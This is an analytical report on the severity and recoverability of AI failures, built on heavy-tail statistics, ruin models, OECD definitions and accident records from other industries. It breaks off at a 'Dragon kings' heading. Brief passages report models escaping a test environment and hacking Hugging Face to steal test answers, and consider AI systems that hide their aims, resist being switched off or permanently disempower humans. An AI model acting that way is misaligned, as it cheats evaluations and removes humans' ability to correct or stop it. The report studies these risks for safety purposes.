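# How severe AI failures can become, and whether early ones can be recovered from

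## What does it mean to say that AI failures are survivable?

AI systems fail often, and people have mostly been able to repair the damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reported that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, held more than 1,000 entries. Researchers disagree about whether repair will remain possible as AI systems become more capable. Some expect failures to grow gradually, so that engineers and governments can learn from each one before a worse one arrives. Others expect a rare failure so large or so final that there is no chance to try again. People often confuse two questions in this debate, how large a failure can get and whether anyone can correct course afterwards.

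A small, well-documented failure began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to look up bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a traveller could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied, and got no refund. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. An airline employee had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so the company could fix it.

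Loss of control is a contrasting, hypothetical case in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. It might last an hour or be permanent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, sees a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently disempower humans and leave them little opportunity to resist. After such a coup, no tribunal would have power over the party at fault.

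Both cases fit on a single scale of harm, with C$812 near the bottom and the loss of humanity's entire future at the top. Somewhere between them, harm becomes impossible to repair, but a scale that measures only size doesn't show where.

### Terms for size and terms for recovery

Severity is the size of the harm that one failure causes, in money, lives or another stated unit. Which harms are counted depends on the unit. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a breach could cause documented psychological harm to 10,000 users and still fall below both thresholds.

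It is equally hard to decide what counts as one failure. Gomez and colleagues discuss Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. On their five-level severity scale, a single image might score 2 or 3, while millions of images together reach 4 or 5. An analyst can therefore record the same facts as many mild failures or one severe failure, and any claim about how often severe AI failures occur depends on that choice.

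A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused far less or none. Gomez and colleagues examined ten cases, including an exposed database on a platform for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The actual harm was rated 2 to 3, but it could have been rated 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. Calling an event a near miss always requires judging what would have happened otherwise, and competent investigators can disagree about that.

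A warning shot is a survivable failure that shows a larger danger of the same kind. It must be visible to outsiders, unlike a near miss, which a company can keep to itself. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) applied the term to an episode that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its most advanced models had escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Warning shot* (2023) uses the term more narrowly, for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of something still worse by raising concern, and uses "warning sign" for lesser events. By that standard, the Hugging Face episode was only a warning sign. The wider sense is more useful for AI because it has not yet caused a global catastrophe.

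The remaining terms concern recovery. An absorbing state, a term from the mathematics of random processes, is a condition that a system never leaves once it enters. Extinction is one example, and permanent loss of human control would be another. The recovery threshold is the severity beyond which the people affected can no longer repair the damage and try again. It depends on who they are and what reserves they have, so one group may be able to recover from a loss that another cannot.

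A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. An attempt can be critical whether or not failure is likely. Boarding an airliner is a critical try with respect to the passenger's own life, but few people worry much about it, because a long record of flights and crash investigations has made failure very unlikely. A critical try becomes alarming when failure is reasonably probable, or when nobody can tell how probable it is.

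### How the OECD classifies AI failures

Governments have their own terms for AI failures, many of them from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on more than 30 existing frameworks and legal instruments. It separates potential harm from actual harm and grades each by seriousness.

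| Term | Kind of harm | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Potential | An event, or series of events, that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | Potential | An event, or series of events, that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | Actual | Harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
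| Serious AI incident | Actual | A death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | Actual | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may overwhelm its own means of coping |

Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property, so Moffatt's case is an ordinary AI incident. They class near misses as hazards, because a hazard is something that could have led to harm. In everyday use, a near miss can also be an event that did a little damage and could have done a great deal. They class such an event as an incident, and that label doesn't show how close it came to being worse.

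The top category, AI disaster, is very broad. It includes both immediate, local harm and widespread, long-lasting harm. A failure that overwhelmed one city's emergency services would qualify, and so would the permanent end of human control over the planet. The definitions do not distinguish between a disaster from which a society recovers and one from which it does not.

Perset and Aranda's annex on the dimensions of harm lists reversibility separately from severity and geographic scale. The OECD's later reporting form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 criteria, but none covers whether the harm is reversible. The closest is an optional field for actions taken, which includes remediation as a choice. Severity is one of the seven mandatory criteria, and the person filing the report chooses it from a list that runs from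 hazard to disaster. Even with a complete set of reports, a regulator could therefore count the disasters but not tell how many were irreversible.

Gomez and colleagues developed their own scheme for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and it includes irreversibility as a separate test. They assess irreversibility in four layers, in order: containing the incident, restoring control, restoring the technical systems, and returning society to its earlier state. The order is useful because an incident can be contained and the systems restored even when society cannot return to its earlier state. In a case like the deepfakes, a company can block new images and correct its model within days, but it cannot recall the copies people have already saved and shared.

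### Recoverable for whom?

Calling an AI failure "survivable" describes it from the perspective of the people who are left. A death is irreversible for the person who dies, and a bankruptcy may be irreversible for the firm, but society can often correct course after either. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, engineers can change the software and regulators can change the rules, which makes later pedestrians safer but doesn't help the one who died.

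The loss of NASA's Mars Observer probe ended the mission but killed no one. NASA launched the probe in 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was to enter orbit around Mars. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, observes that a scientist who had staked part of a career on the probe had only one chance, while humanity as a whole lost some money and could build other probes.

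The dispute about AI mostly concerns society, and above all humanity as a whole. The OECD's definition of a disaster measures the damage against what a community can manage with its own resources, which leaves open the possibility of outside help. A ruined town can get help from the rest of its country, and a ruined country from its neighbours. But if a failure exceeded humanity's capacity to cope, there would be no one else to help.

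### Two claims that people often merge

People who warn about extreme AI failures usually have two claims in mind, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that severity has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, so a few events can make up most of the total harm. The second is that some outcomes are absorbing, meaning that once they happen, there is no way back.

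Epidemics have a heavy tail, meaning that most kill few people and a handful account for a large share of all deaths. Humanity has so far recovered from all of them. Grey and Segerie cite the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. They class both as catastrophic rather than existential because populations eventually recovered. People could also study what had happened, although in the case of the plague this took centuries.

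A gambler who stakes one dollar at a time shows the reverse. No single loss is larger than a dollar, so the losses have no tail. But zero is an absorbing state, because a gambler who reaches it has nothing left to bet. Suppose the gambler starts with *n* dollars, wins each round with probability *p*, and plays without limit against a casino that never runs out of money. If *p* is one half or less, the gambler is certain to be ruined eventually. If *p* is greater than one half, the probability of ruin is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ⁿ. With ten dollars and a 60% chance of winning each round, that is about 1.7%. The risk of ruin depends on the size of the reserve and the odds of each bet, and neither can be learned from the largest past loss.

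An absorbing outcome need not involve many deaths. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody could remove as an existential risk. Such a regime might take power with less bloodshed than an ordinary civil war, and it would rank below the 1918 influenza on a scale that counted only lives. Their spectrum of risks runs from individual and local harms, through catastrophic ones that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, to existential ones. The step from local to catastrophic is mainly a matter of numbers, while the step from catastrophic to existential depends on whether recovery is possible.

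The two claims also call for different evidence and different remedies. If an AI failure destroyed $50 billion of property next year, it would strengthen the case for a heavy tail but provide almost no evidence about absorbing states. Proof that an AI system could make itself impossible to switch off would be direct evidence about recovery, even if the system had not yet done any harm. Insurance and financial reserves can help with a very large loss if people are still able to rebuild, but only prevention works against an absorbing state.

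### The origin of the dispute in 2022

The current form of the argument dates from June 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. AGI means AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. The third item on the list is that alignment, meaning building AI systems that reliably act as people intend, has to work on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because an unaligned system at that level would kill everyone and leave no one to try again. Yudkowsky allowed that researchers could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, and that people with unlimited retries would solve alignment within a hundred years. But he attributed most of the danger to having to get the important things right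 the first time, a position he restated in 2026.

In a reply the same month, Christiano agreed that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accused Yudkowsky of often shifting between the two claims, and argued that researchers can learn a lot by trial and error while the stakes are still low. Yudkowsky also accepts that weaker systems provide information, so the remaining dispute is over how far lessons from weaker systems or safer settings apply to stronger systems in dangerous settings.

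## How does a heavy tail change what small failures can teach?

Even if lessons from weak AI systems carried over perfectly to strong ones, people would still need to experience enough small failures to learn those lessons before a ruinous one happened. How many small failures they can expect first depends on how quickly failures become rarer as they become more severe. Statisticians study this in the tail of a distribution, the part that covers extreme values.

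### Two kinds of tail

An exponential distribution has a thin tail. If the mean severity is μ, the chance that a failure exceeds severity *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = e^(−*x*/μ)

Each time the severity threshold rises by the mean, μ, the chance that a failure exceeds it is divided by e, about 2.7. About one failure in 22,000 is more than ten times as severe as the mean, and about one in 485 million is more than twenty times as severe.

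The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a heavy tail. It starts at a minimum severity *m*, and for any *x* above that minimum

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

where α is the tail exponent, the number that sets how fast large events become rare. Each doubling of severity divides the chance by 2^α, however severe the failure already is. With α = 2 the mean is 2*m*. About one failure in 400 is then more than ten times the mean, and one in 1,600 is more than twenty times the mean. The step from ten to twenty means makes a failure 22,000 times rarer in the exponential case and only four times rarer in the Pareto case.

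*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives a simple way to generate numbers from a Pareto distribution with *m* = 1 and α = 1, which is to pick a number at random between 0 and 1 and divide 1 by it. The result exceeds 10 one time in ten, 100 one time in a hundred, and a million one time in a million.

A pure power law, such as the Pareto distribution, looks the same at every scale. Newman proves in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that no other distribution has this property, and gives the example of computer files. If files of two kilobytes are a quarter as common as files of one kilobyte, then files of two megabytes are also a quarter as common as files of one megabyte. If the severity of failures follows a pure power law, the chance that a failure that reaches a given severity will turn out to be at least ten times worse is the same whether that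 severity is mild or extreme.

The difference matters most when a failure breaks the previous record. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a book by the statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb, gives the example of an engineer who builds levees to withstand the worst flood on record. That flood was worse than every earlier one, so an engineer who had followed this rule before it would have built too low. With an exponential tail the error is modest, because half of all new records exceed the old one by less than 0.7 times the mean. With a Pareto tail and α = 1, half of all new records are at least double the old one, and with α = 0.5 half are at least four times as large.

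Some heavy tails are not Pareto tails. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve, has a finite mean and variance. Taleb warns that it behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very heavy-tailed one when it is high. Newman shows data that span many orders of magnitude without following a power law, including the sizes of forest fires, which may follow one only up to a cutoff. The Pareto case is therefore a model to reason with, and nobody has shown that AI failures follow it.

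### Why averages mislead

Averaging small failures, the most natural way to learn from them, doesn't work for some heavy tails. If we divide severities into tenfold bands (*m* to 10*m*, 10*m* to 100*m*, and so on), severity rises by a factor of 10 from each band to the next, while the chance of a failure falling in the band drops by a factor of 10^α. Each band therefore contributes 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean as the band below it.

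If α is greater than 1, each band contributes less than the last, and the contributions add up to a finite mean, α*m*/(α − 1). If α equals 1, every band contributes the same amount, and if α is below 1, each contributes more than the last. The bands never end, so the mean is infinite in both cases. The variance depends on the square of severity, which rises by a factor of 100 from band to band, so the variance is infinite whenever α is 2 or less.

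Any actual list of failures has a finite average, even when the distribution behind it has an infinite mean. Newman explains that if many groups of researchers each averaged their own sample, most would get a fairly small number, but occasionally one would get an enormous number. No single average would be a reliable guide to the next sample. Waiting for more data wouldn't help either, because, as Chen and Wang point out, the average of a growing sample from such a distribution rises without limit.

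An average can be unreliable even when the true mean is finite. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculated how many observations of a heavy-tailed quantity give an average as stable as 30 observations from a bell curve. A Pareto tail with α = 3, which has a finite mean and variance, requires 543. A tail with α of about 1.14, which corresponds to the "80/20" rule that a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total, requires over a billion more than the bell curve does. According to Taleb's book, 92% of observations in an 80/20 distribution fall below the true mean, so someone who saw only a handful of losses would usually underestimate the average loss by a lot.

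Insurers normally rely on pooling, because a large number of independent losses is easier to predict than a single one. But Chen and Wang report a proof that pooling makes matters worse for independent Pareto losses with α of 1 or less. For any threshold above the minimum loss, an insurer that takes a tenth of each of ten such risks is more likely to exceed it than an insurer that takes the whole of one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control extreme risks. Total expected harm can rise even while the incident rate falls.

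### Real harm has a ceiling

No failure can kill more people than are alive or destroy more property than exists. The mean and variance of real losses are therefore finite, even when they are infinite in the model. But this limit does not make averages safe to use.

Suppose that severity follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, cut off at a million times the minimum. The cutoff makes the mean finite, at 1,000 times the minimum. About 68% of that mean comes from failures between a hundred thousand and a million times the minimum, but only about one failure in 460 is that severe. A record of 100 failures therefore has roughly an 80% chance of containing none of the failures that account for most of the expected harm.

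Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, proposed a way to estimate the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity that has a ceiling. They first transform the data with a logarithmic formula that moves the ceiling to infinity but barely changes values far below it. They then fit a heavy tail to the transformed data and use the fitted curve to calculate the mean of the original quantity. They call this the "shadow mean" because it is not visible in the data.

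*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applied the method to war, using 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. It rescaled the death tolls to today's world population and took 7.2 billion deaths as the ceiling. The fitted exponent was about 0.63, which would make the mean infinite without a ceiling. For conflicts with at least 145,000 rescaled deaths, the average in the record was 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other minimum sizes, the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) found an apparently infinite mean for epidemics.

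The estimate for war holds up well against errors in the historical data. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the largest conflicts, the exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of trials. A ceiling of 9 billion raised the shadow mean only to 40.4 million. The estimate's weak point is that the correction depends on the tail keeping its shape well beyond the observed data, in which no conflict killed more than 19% of the people then alive.

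### How many close calls come before ruin?

A short calculation, which is this report's own, shows how the tail affects the number of chances to learn. Let *R* be the recovery threshold. Call any failure with a severity of at least *R*/10 a close call, whether or not it turns out to pass *R*. In the Pareto case, the chance that a close call passes *R* is

P(*X* > *R*) / P(*X* > *R*/10) = (*m*/*R*)^α / (10*m*/*R*)^α = 10^(−α)

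Both the minimum *m* and *R* cancel out. If close calls are independent and nothing changes between them, the expected number up to and including the first that passes *R* is one divided by that chance, or 10^α. In the exponential case, the chance depends on the ratio of *R* to the mean. If *R* is twenty times the mean, a close call starts at twice the mean, and the chance that it passes *R* is e^(−18).

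People may also learn from close calls. Suppose each one they survive halves the chance that the next one passes *R*. The last column of the table gives the chance that they are ever ruined, however many close calls follow.

| Tail | Expected close calls, including the one that passes *R* | Chance that the first one passes *R* | Eventual chance of ruin with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | about 3 | 32% | 51% |
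| Pareto, α = 1 | 10 | 10% | 19% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| Exponential, *R* at 20 means | about 66 million | 1 in 66 million | 1 in 33 million |

Without learning, every row eventually ends in ruin, although in the exponential case that could take longer than anyone needs to plan for. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case for extreme caution on this in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argue that a small risk of ruin seems reasonable each time people take it, but ruin becomes nearly certain if they keep taking it. At one chance in 10,000 per exposure, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures.

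Learning can keep eventual ruin from being certain, but only if it is fast enough. If the chance of ruin halves with each close call, the successive chances *p*, *p*/2, *p*/4 and so on add up to 2*p*, and the eventual chance of ruin cannot exceed that total. If the second close call instead carries half the original chance, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, the total grows without limit and ruin is still certain, even though each close call is safer than the one before. If each survived close call cuts the chance by only a tenth, the eventual chance of ruin is about 97%, 64% and 10% for α of 0.5, 1 and 2.

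Even fast learning does not reduce the risk from the first close call. That event accounts for 10 of the 19 percentage points of eventual risk with α = 1, and for 32 of the 51 with α = 0.5. People can reduce this part of the risk only by using knowledge from milder failures or by taking precautions that don't depend on having seen a failure.

### What the numbers depend on

The *R*/10 threshold for a close call is arbitrary. If everything from *R*/100 upwards counts, the expected numbers rise from about 3, 10 and 100 to 10, 100 and 10,000, which gives people far more practice. But they would have to apply lessons from failures up to a hundred times smaller than the one they need to prevent. The calculation assumes that such lessons apply, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether they do.

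It also assumes that close calls arrive one at a time. Correlated failures, in which many systems fail together because they share a model or a flaw, would leave no time to learn from one before the next. If a single flaw triggers five close calls in one week, with α = 1, the chance that at least one passes *R* is 41%. It would be 18% if the five had come one at a time and people had halved the risk after each.

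The numbers are counts of failures, so an analyst needs a failure rate to turn them into dates. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of the most advanced AI, uses a simple insurance model in which adverse events arrive at a constant average rate and each causes a loss of random size. At one close call every two years, ten would take twenty years. If the rate rises as companies deploy more systems, ten could happen much sooner.

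The reassuring result in the exponential row depends heavily on the typical size of failures. If AI systems took on more consequential work and the mean severity rose tenfold, *R* would lie at two means instead of twenty, and the expected number of close calls would fall from 66 million to six. A thin tail therefore gives strong protection only while ordinary failures stay far below the recovery threshold. With a Pareto tail, a tenfold rise in the minimum *m* would make close calls more frequent, by a factor of 10^α while they remain rare, but would not change the chance that each one passes *R*.

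A ceiling on harm matters when *R* lies near it, and Taleb and Cirillo distinguish several ways to model it. One is to cut the distribution off at the ceiling and spread the removed probability over the values below. With α = 1 and *R* at half the ceiling, this lowers the chance that a close call passes *R* from 10% to about 5%. Another is to count every value above the ceiling as equal to it, which leaves the chance at 10%. The second seems better suited to extinction, since an event powerful enough to kill twice the world's population would still kill everyone.

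Finally, α has to stay fixed and people have to know its value. Small failures are more useful for estimating α than averages suggest. In his book, Taleb recommends estimating α first and calculating the mean from it, because the spacing of ordinary events contains information about extreme ones that have not yet happened. By Newman's formula, the standard error of the estimate is α divided by the square root of the number of events. (Newman's own exponent is one higher than α as defined here.) With 25 failures and an estimate of 1, the true α could plausibly be between 0.6 and 1.4, and the expected number of close calls between 4 and 25. The estimation method also matters. Newman generated a million random numbers with an exponent equivalent to α = 1.5. Fitting a straight line to their histogram gave 1.26, while the recommended formula gave the right answer.

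Researchers already use this kind of extrapolation on AI systems. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from a small set of test queries and the probability that each one draws out a particular behaviour from a model. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores based on these probabilities, then extends it to estimate how likely the worst query among, say, a million would be to draw out the behaviour. It forecasts how likely a behaviour is, not how much harm it does, but in both cases a small sample can be used to estimate a rare extreme if the tail keeps its form. The paper cautions that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme part of the tail.

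### What can survivors infer from having survived?

People who have seen no ruinous failure might estimate the risk of one without modelling the tail, by counting the failures they have survived. Drug researchers do something similar when a trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. If each failure has a chance *p* of being ruinous, the chance of surviving *n* failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, presents this "rule of three" as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for samples larger than 30, and warns that zero events do not prove a treatment safe. Reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and for how long.

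After 1,000 AI failures without ruin, the rule puts the chance of ruin per failure at no more than about 0.3%. At 0.3% per failure, the chance of ruin over the next 1,000 failures would be 95%, so surviving the first 1,000 does not rule out a high chance of ruin in the next 1,000. A shorter record gives a weaker bound. After ten survived close calls, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% for the chance that the next one passes *R*.

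The bound is a worst case, and the true risk may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of side effects nobody has observed. If AI failures followed a Pareto tail with α = 1 and *R* were a million times the minimum, the chance of ruin per failure would be one in a million, which is 1/3,000 of the bound from 1,000 failures. The rule has the advantage of assuming nothing about the shape of the tail, but it does assume that conditions stay the same. A record of chatbots that only answer questions therefore puts no limit on the risk from agents that can act, or from a system that hides its aims until it is strong.

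Absorbing states are also harder to learn about, because only survivors have records to consult. In the essay *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that people's attitudes to danger come from trial and error with hazards such as wild animals, wars and epidemics, which have struck many times and left people alive to learn from them. Nobody has learned this way from a hazard that leaves no survivors.

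Some researchers think that this also distorts estimates of risk. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model based on the chance that a catastrophe happened and the chance that humans would have survived it. If the catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and humans had a 10% chance of surviving it, it appears in only 9% of the histories that contain surviving humans. A survivor who estimated the risk from the historical record would put it at less than a fifth of its real level. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes of this kind occur, including asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

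*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* rejects that conclusion and argues that unobservable catastrophes do not bias estimates from the historical record. The answer depends largely on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. If they may, their survival is evidence of a low risk, since survival is more likely when the risk is low. If they have to take their existence as given, they can learn little from a clean record about events that would have destroyed the record and everyone who could read it.

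In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoided the problem for cosmic disasters that would destroy the Earth. They used the ages of planets and the fairly late formation of the Earth, which do not depend on whether human observers were lucky, to calculate with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. There is no comparable evidence for AI, because nobody can observe other civilisations that have built it.

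### Combining the tail with the absorbing state

In a table that contrasts ordinary risk management with precaution, Taleb and colleagues group thin tails with recoverable harm and heavy tails with irreversible harm. Heavy tails and irreversible harm often go together, since a heavy tail makes it more likely that a single event will pass the recovery threshold. But either can occur without the other, and what people can learn from small failures differs across the four combinations of tail and recoverability.

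| Tail | Absorbing state | Example | What small failures can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | No | Drownings in swimming pools, from a country's point of view | Averages settle quickly, and people can use them to set budgets and improve safety |
| Thin | Yes | A gambler who stakes one dollar at a time | Losses reveal the odds of each bet, and the gambler can stop while some money is left |
| Heavy | No | Epidemics so far, from humanity's point of view | Averages mislead, but people can estimate the tail exponent, and can study even the worst event afterwards |
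| Heavy | Yes | An AI failure that could permanently end human control, if severity has a heavy tail | People may get only a few close calls, or none, and nobody can correct course after the worst event |

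## Do accidents in other technologies have heavy tails, and does AI share the causes?

The record of severe AI failures is too short to show how heavy their tail is. Several older technologies have longer records, and accidents in some of them have tails so heavy that the fitted curve has an infinite mean. These records are a useful guide to AI only if AI shares the causes of those heavy tails.

### Nuclear accidents

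In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents in the nuclear power industry from 1946 to 2014. They measured each accident's cost in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, at $166 billion, made up about 60% of the total. They fitted a Pareto tail with α of about 0.55 to the 59 accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million. With a tail that heavy, an accident whose cost reaches a given level has a 28% chance of costing more than ten times that amount.

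The 44 accidents of that size before 1980 were typically costlier, with a median of $283 million against $77 million for later ones, but their tail was lighter. Wheatley and colleagues describe it as exponential, though it can't have been exactly so. The largest of 44 draws from an exponential distribution is usually about six times the median, while the costliest accident of the period, at Rocky Flats in the United States, came to $8.2 billion, or 29 times the median.

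Reforms after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 may have prevented many moderate accidents but not the extreme ones. Operators may also have begun to report more small accidents, which would lower the median without making any plant safer. The rate of costly accidents per reactor fell over the same decades, so accidents can become rarer and typically milder while the tail gets heavier. A falling rate of AI incidents would therefore be weak evidence about the worst incidents.

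### Data breaches and other cyber losses

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 data breaches, mostly in the United States, and found a tail exponent α of about 0.7 for those that exposed more than 70,000 records. The exponent was similar for businesses, schools, governments and medical institutions. They point out that, with this exponent, total losses grow more than proportionally with time even if breaches arrive at a constant rate, because longer periods tend to include larger breaches. Doubling the period multiplies the typical total by about 2.7.

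*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) found an even heavier tail in 619 large breaches, with α falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. It also estimated that the largest possible breach at the time was about 200 million records. But Yahoo had already suffered a breach of nearly 3 billion accounts in 2013 (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023, *Time dynamics of cyber risk*), and its full size became public only after the estimate. A maximum estimated from known events may therefore reflect only the largest one noticed so far.

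The evidence is less clear for financial losses. Eling and colleagues estimated α separately for malicious and negligent incidents in two databases and got values from 0.64 to 1.15. Three of the four 95% confidence intervals include 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite. Chen and Wang quote a range of 0.6 to 0.7 from earlier work, including *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019), which separated everyday cyber losses from extreme ones.

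The closest parallel to a correlated AI failure is a cyber incident that hits many organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used Google's Gemini model to pick more than 150 such events out of insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured size by the number of organisations that made a claim, and their fit corresponds to an α of 0.74. They extrapolate that an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data, costing perhaps $200 billion, would happen about once every 206 years. The standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years, three times the estimate.

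### Accidents with a built-in limit

A car crash can kill the people in a few vehicles and some bystanders. No single crash can make up much of a country's road deaths, so the yearly total changes slowly and people can use it to judge whether safety measures work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits safety research funded by insurers with part of a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. An airliner carries more people, but the number of seats still limits how many passengers can die in one crash.

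The number of seats limits deaths on board, but not every kind of harm. According to Chen and Wang, a Swiss standard for testing insurers' solvency uses α = 1 as the default for some aircraft insurance. When hijackers flew airliners into buildings in September 2001, US losses were roughly $150 billion in 2026 dollars, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

AI systems differ in the same way. If a chatbot gives one customer bad advice, the harm is limited to what that customer can do by following it. The harm an agent can do depends on what it can access, which might be one person's calendar or a bank's payment system.

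### Power law or lognormal?

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a Pareto tail is a straight line and a lognormal tail bends slowly downwards. With few data points, people cannot reliably tell them apart by eye. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, introduced a more careful method, which Henderson and colleagues used on their data on cyber events.

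To apply the method, a researcher finds the power law that makes the data most probable and measures the largest gap between its cumulative curve and that of the data. The researcher then generates many artificial data sets from this power law, fits a new power law to each, and measures the largest gap between each set and its own fit. If fewer than 10% of the artificial sets have a larger gap than the real data, a power law is implausible. Finally, the researcher fits a lognormal to the real data, compares how probable each distribution makes the data, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

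The cyber events passed the first test, since 52% of the artificial sets had a larger gap. The lognormal fitted slightly better than the power law, but the difference was too small to choose between them. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman got a similar result for wars and terrorist attacks, which could plausibly follow either distribution. For earthquakes, a power law with a cutoff fitted clearly better than a pure one. Researchers sometimes leave out the lognormal, the most important rival to the power law. Maillart and Sornette tested their power law for data breaches only against a stretched exponential, a curve that can fall more slowly than an ordinary exponential. According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), Edwards and colleagues modelled breach sizes with a lognormal instead.

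| Events | Number | α | How rival distributions did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents since 1980 (Wheatley and colleagues) | 59 | about 0.55 | With earlier accidents included, a lognormal did better than a single Pareto tail |
| Data breaches, 2000–2008 (Maillart and Sornette) | 956, including small ones | 0.7 | A stretched exponential was no improvement above 70,000 records |
| Data breaches, 2007–2015 (Wheatley and colleagues) | 619 | 0.57, falling to 0.37 | A Pareto tail with a ceiling did better than one without |
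| Cyber losses in money (Eling and colleagues) | 34 to 87 in each group | 0.64 to 1.15 | Another study preferred a gamma distribution, which has a thin tail |
| Cyber incidents with several victims (Henderson and colleagues) | over 150 | 0.74 | A lognormal did slightly better, but not significantly |
| Wars (Cirillo and Taleb) | 565 | about 0.63 | In other war data, a lognormal was also plausible |

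Small samples often can't show whether losses follow a Pareto or a lognormal distribution, because the two differ most among the largest events, which are also the rarest. Wheatley and colleagues fitted several distributions to the 100 nuclear accidents above $20 million from the whole period. A lognormal fitted about as well as a two-part Pareto model with α of 0.87 for accidents above $800 million. Under the Pareto model, an accident that has already cost as much as Fukushima has about a 1.8% chance of eventually costing at least 100 times as much. Under the lognormal, the chance is about 0.12%, or one-fifteenth as high. The data are too sparse to show which figure is more accurate, because Fukushima is the only accident of its size.

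### Dragon kings

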